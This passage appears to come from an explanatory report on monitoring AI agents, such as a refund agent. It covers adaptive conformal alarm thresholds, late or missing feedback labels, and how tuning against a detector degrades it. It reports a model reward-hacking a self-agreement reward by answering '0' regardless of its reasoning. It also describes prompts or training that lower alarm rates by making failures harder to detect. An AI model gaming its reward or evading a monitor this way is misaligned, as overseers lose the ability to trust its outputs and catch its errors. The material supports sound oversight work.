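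In Kotte's tests, the adaptive threshold helped when the data changed gradually. It exceeded the error limit in 1 of 25 settings, compared with 15 for a fixed threshold. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both thresholds exceeded the limit among released outputs in 14 of 16 cases, and none of seven step sizes helped. Between 40% and 84% of the outputs were wrong in those cases and the limit was 10%, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of them. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that most work in this area adjusts the threshold and takes the underlying model as given. Adjusting the threshold can't fix scores that no longer rank correct and wrong outputs properly.

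The rule also requires the result of each released output, preferably soon. If customers report wrong refunds after two weeks, the refund agent handles 14,000 requests before the first correction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies updates that must use late results.

Missing reports are more dangerous than late ones. If customers report only one in five wrong refunds and the system counts the rest as correct, reported errors would be 4% of requests even without a monitor. That is below the 5% target, so the rule would keep raising the threshold until the monitor never raised an alarm. Random audits are a safer source of labels than complaints.

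Kotte also proves that labels on released outputs alone can't guarantee a limit on the error rate among those outputs if the data can change arbitrarily. A method that also had labels for withheld outputs, and released nothing until it could certify the error rate, stayed within the limit in all 16 cross-dataset cases. On data where the limit was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. To get such labels, the refund operator would have clerks work out the right amount for each withheld refund.

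### Tuning an agent against its detector

A score can stop indicating failure once somebody uses it to improve the agent. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that train a model to agree with itself. The model answers each question several times and gets a reward for every answer that matches the majority, whether or not the answer is right.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science questions, was giving the final answer "0" to unrelated problems. In the two examples shown, its reasoning reached the correct answer, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was still 0. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed. These answers would have a majority share of 100% and a semantic entropy of 0, the safest possible score on either measure.

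*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. Training with this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect in Qwen2.5-7B trained on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster than in training with correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

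These experiments trained small models on questions with single answers, so they don't show how quickly an agent would learn to evade a monitor that checks whole runs. The same pressure exists without training, though. An engineer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest alarms may have found the prompt that prevents the most failures, or the one whose failures are hardest to detect. For example, if the detection rate drops from 80% to 30%, alarms fall from 240 to 140 per 1,000 requests even though the refund agent still fails on 20% of requests.

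Operators should choose prompts and train agents using checked outcomes, such as whether the customer received the right amount, and not the alarm score. If outcomes are too expensive to check for every run, operators can use one detector for tuning and another for alarms, although both may miss the same failures. After any tuning, operators have to audit unflagged runs again before treating a lower alarm rate as an improvement.
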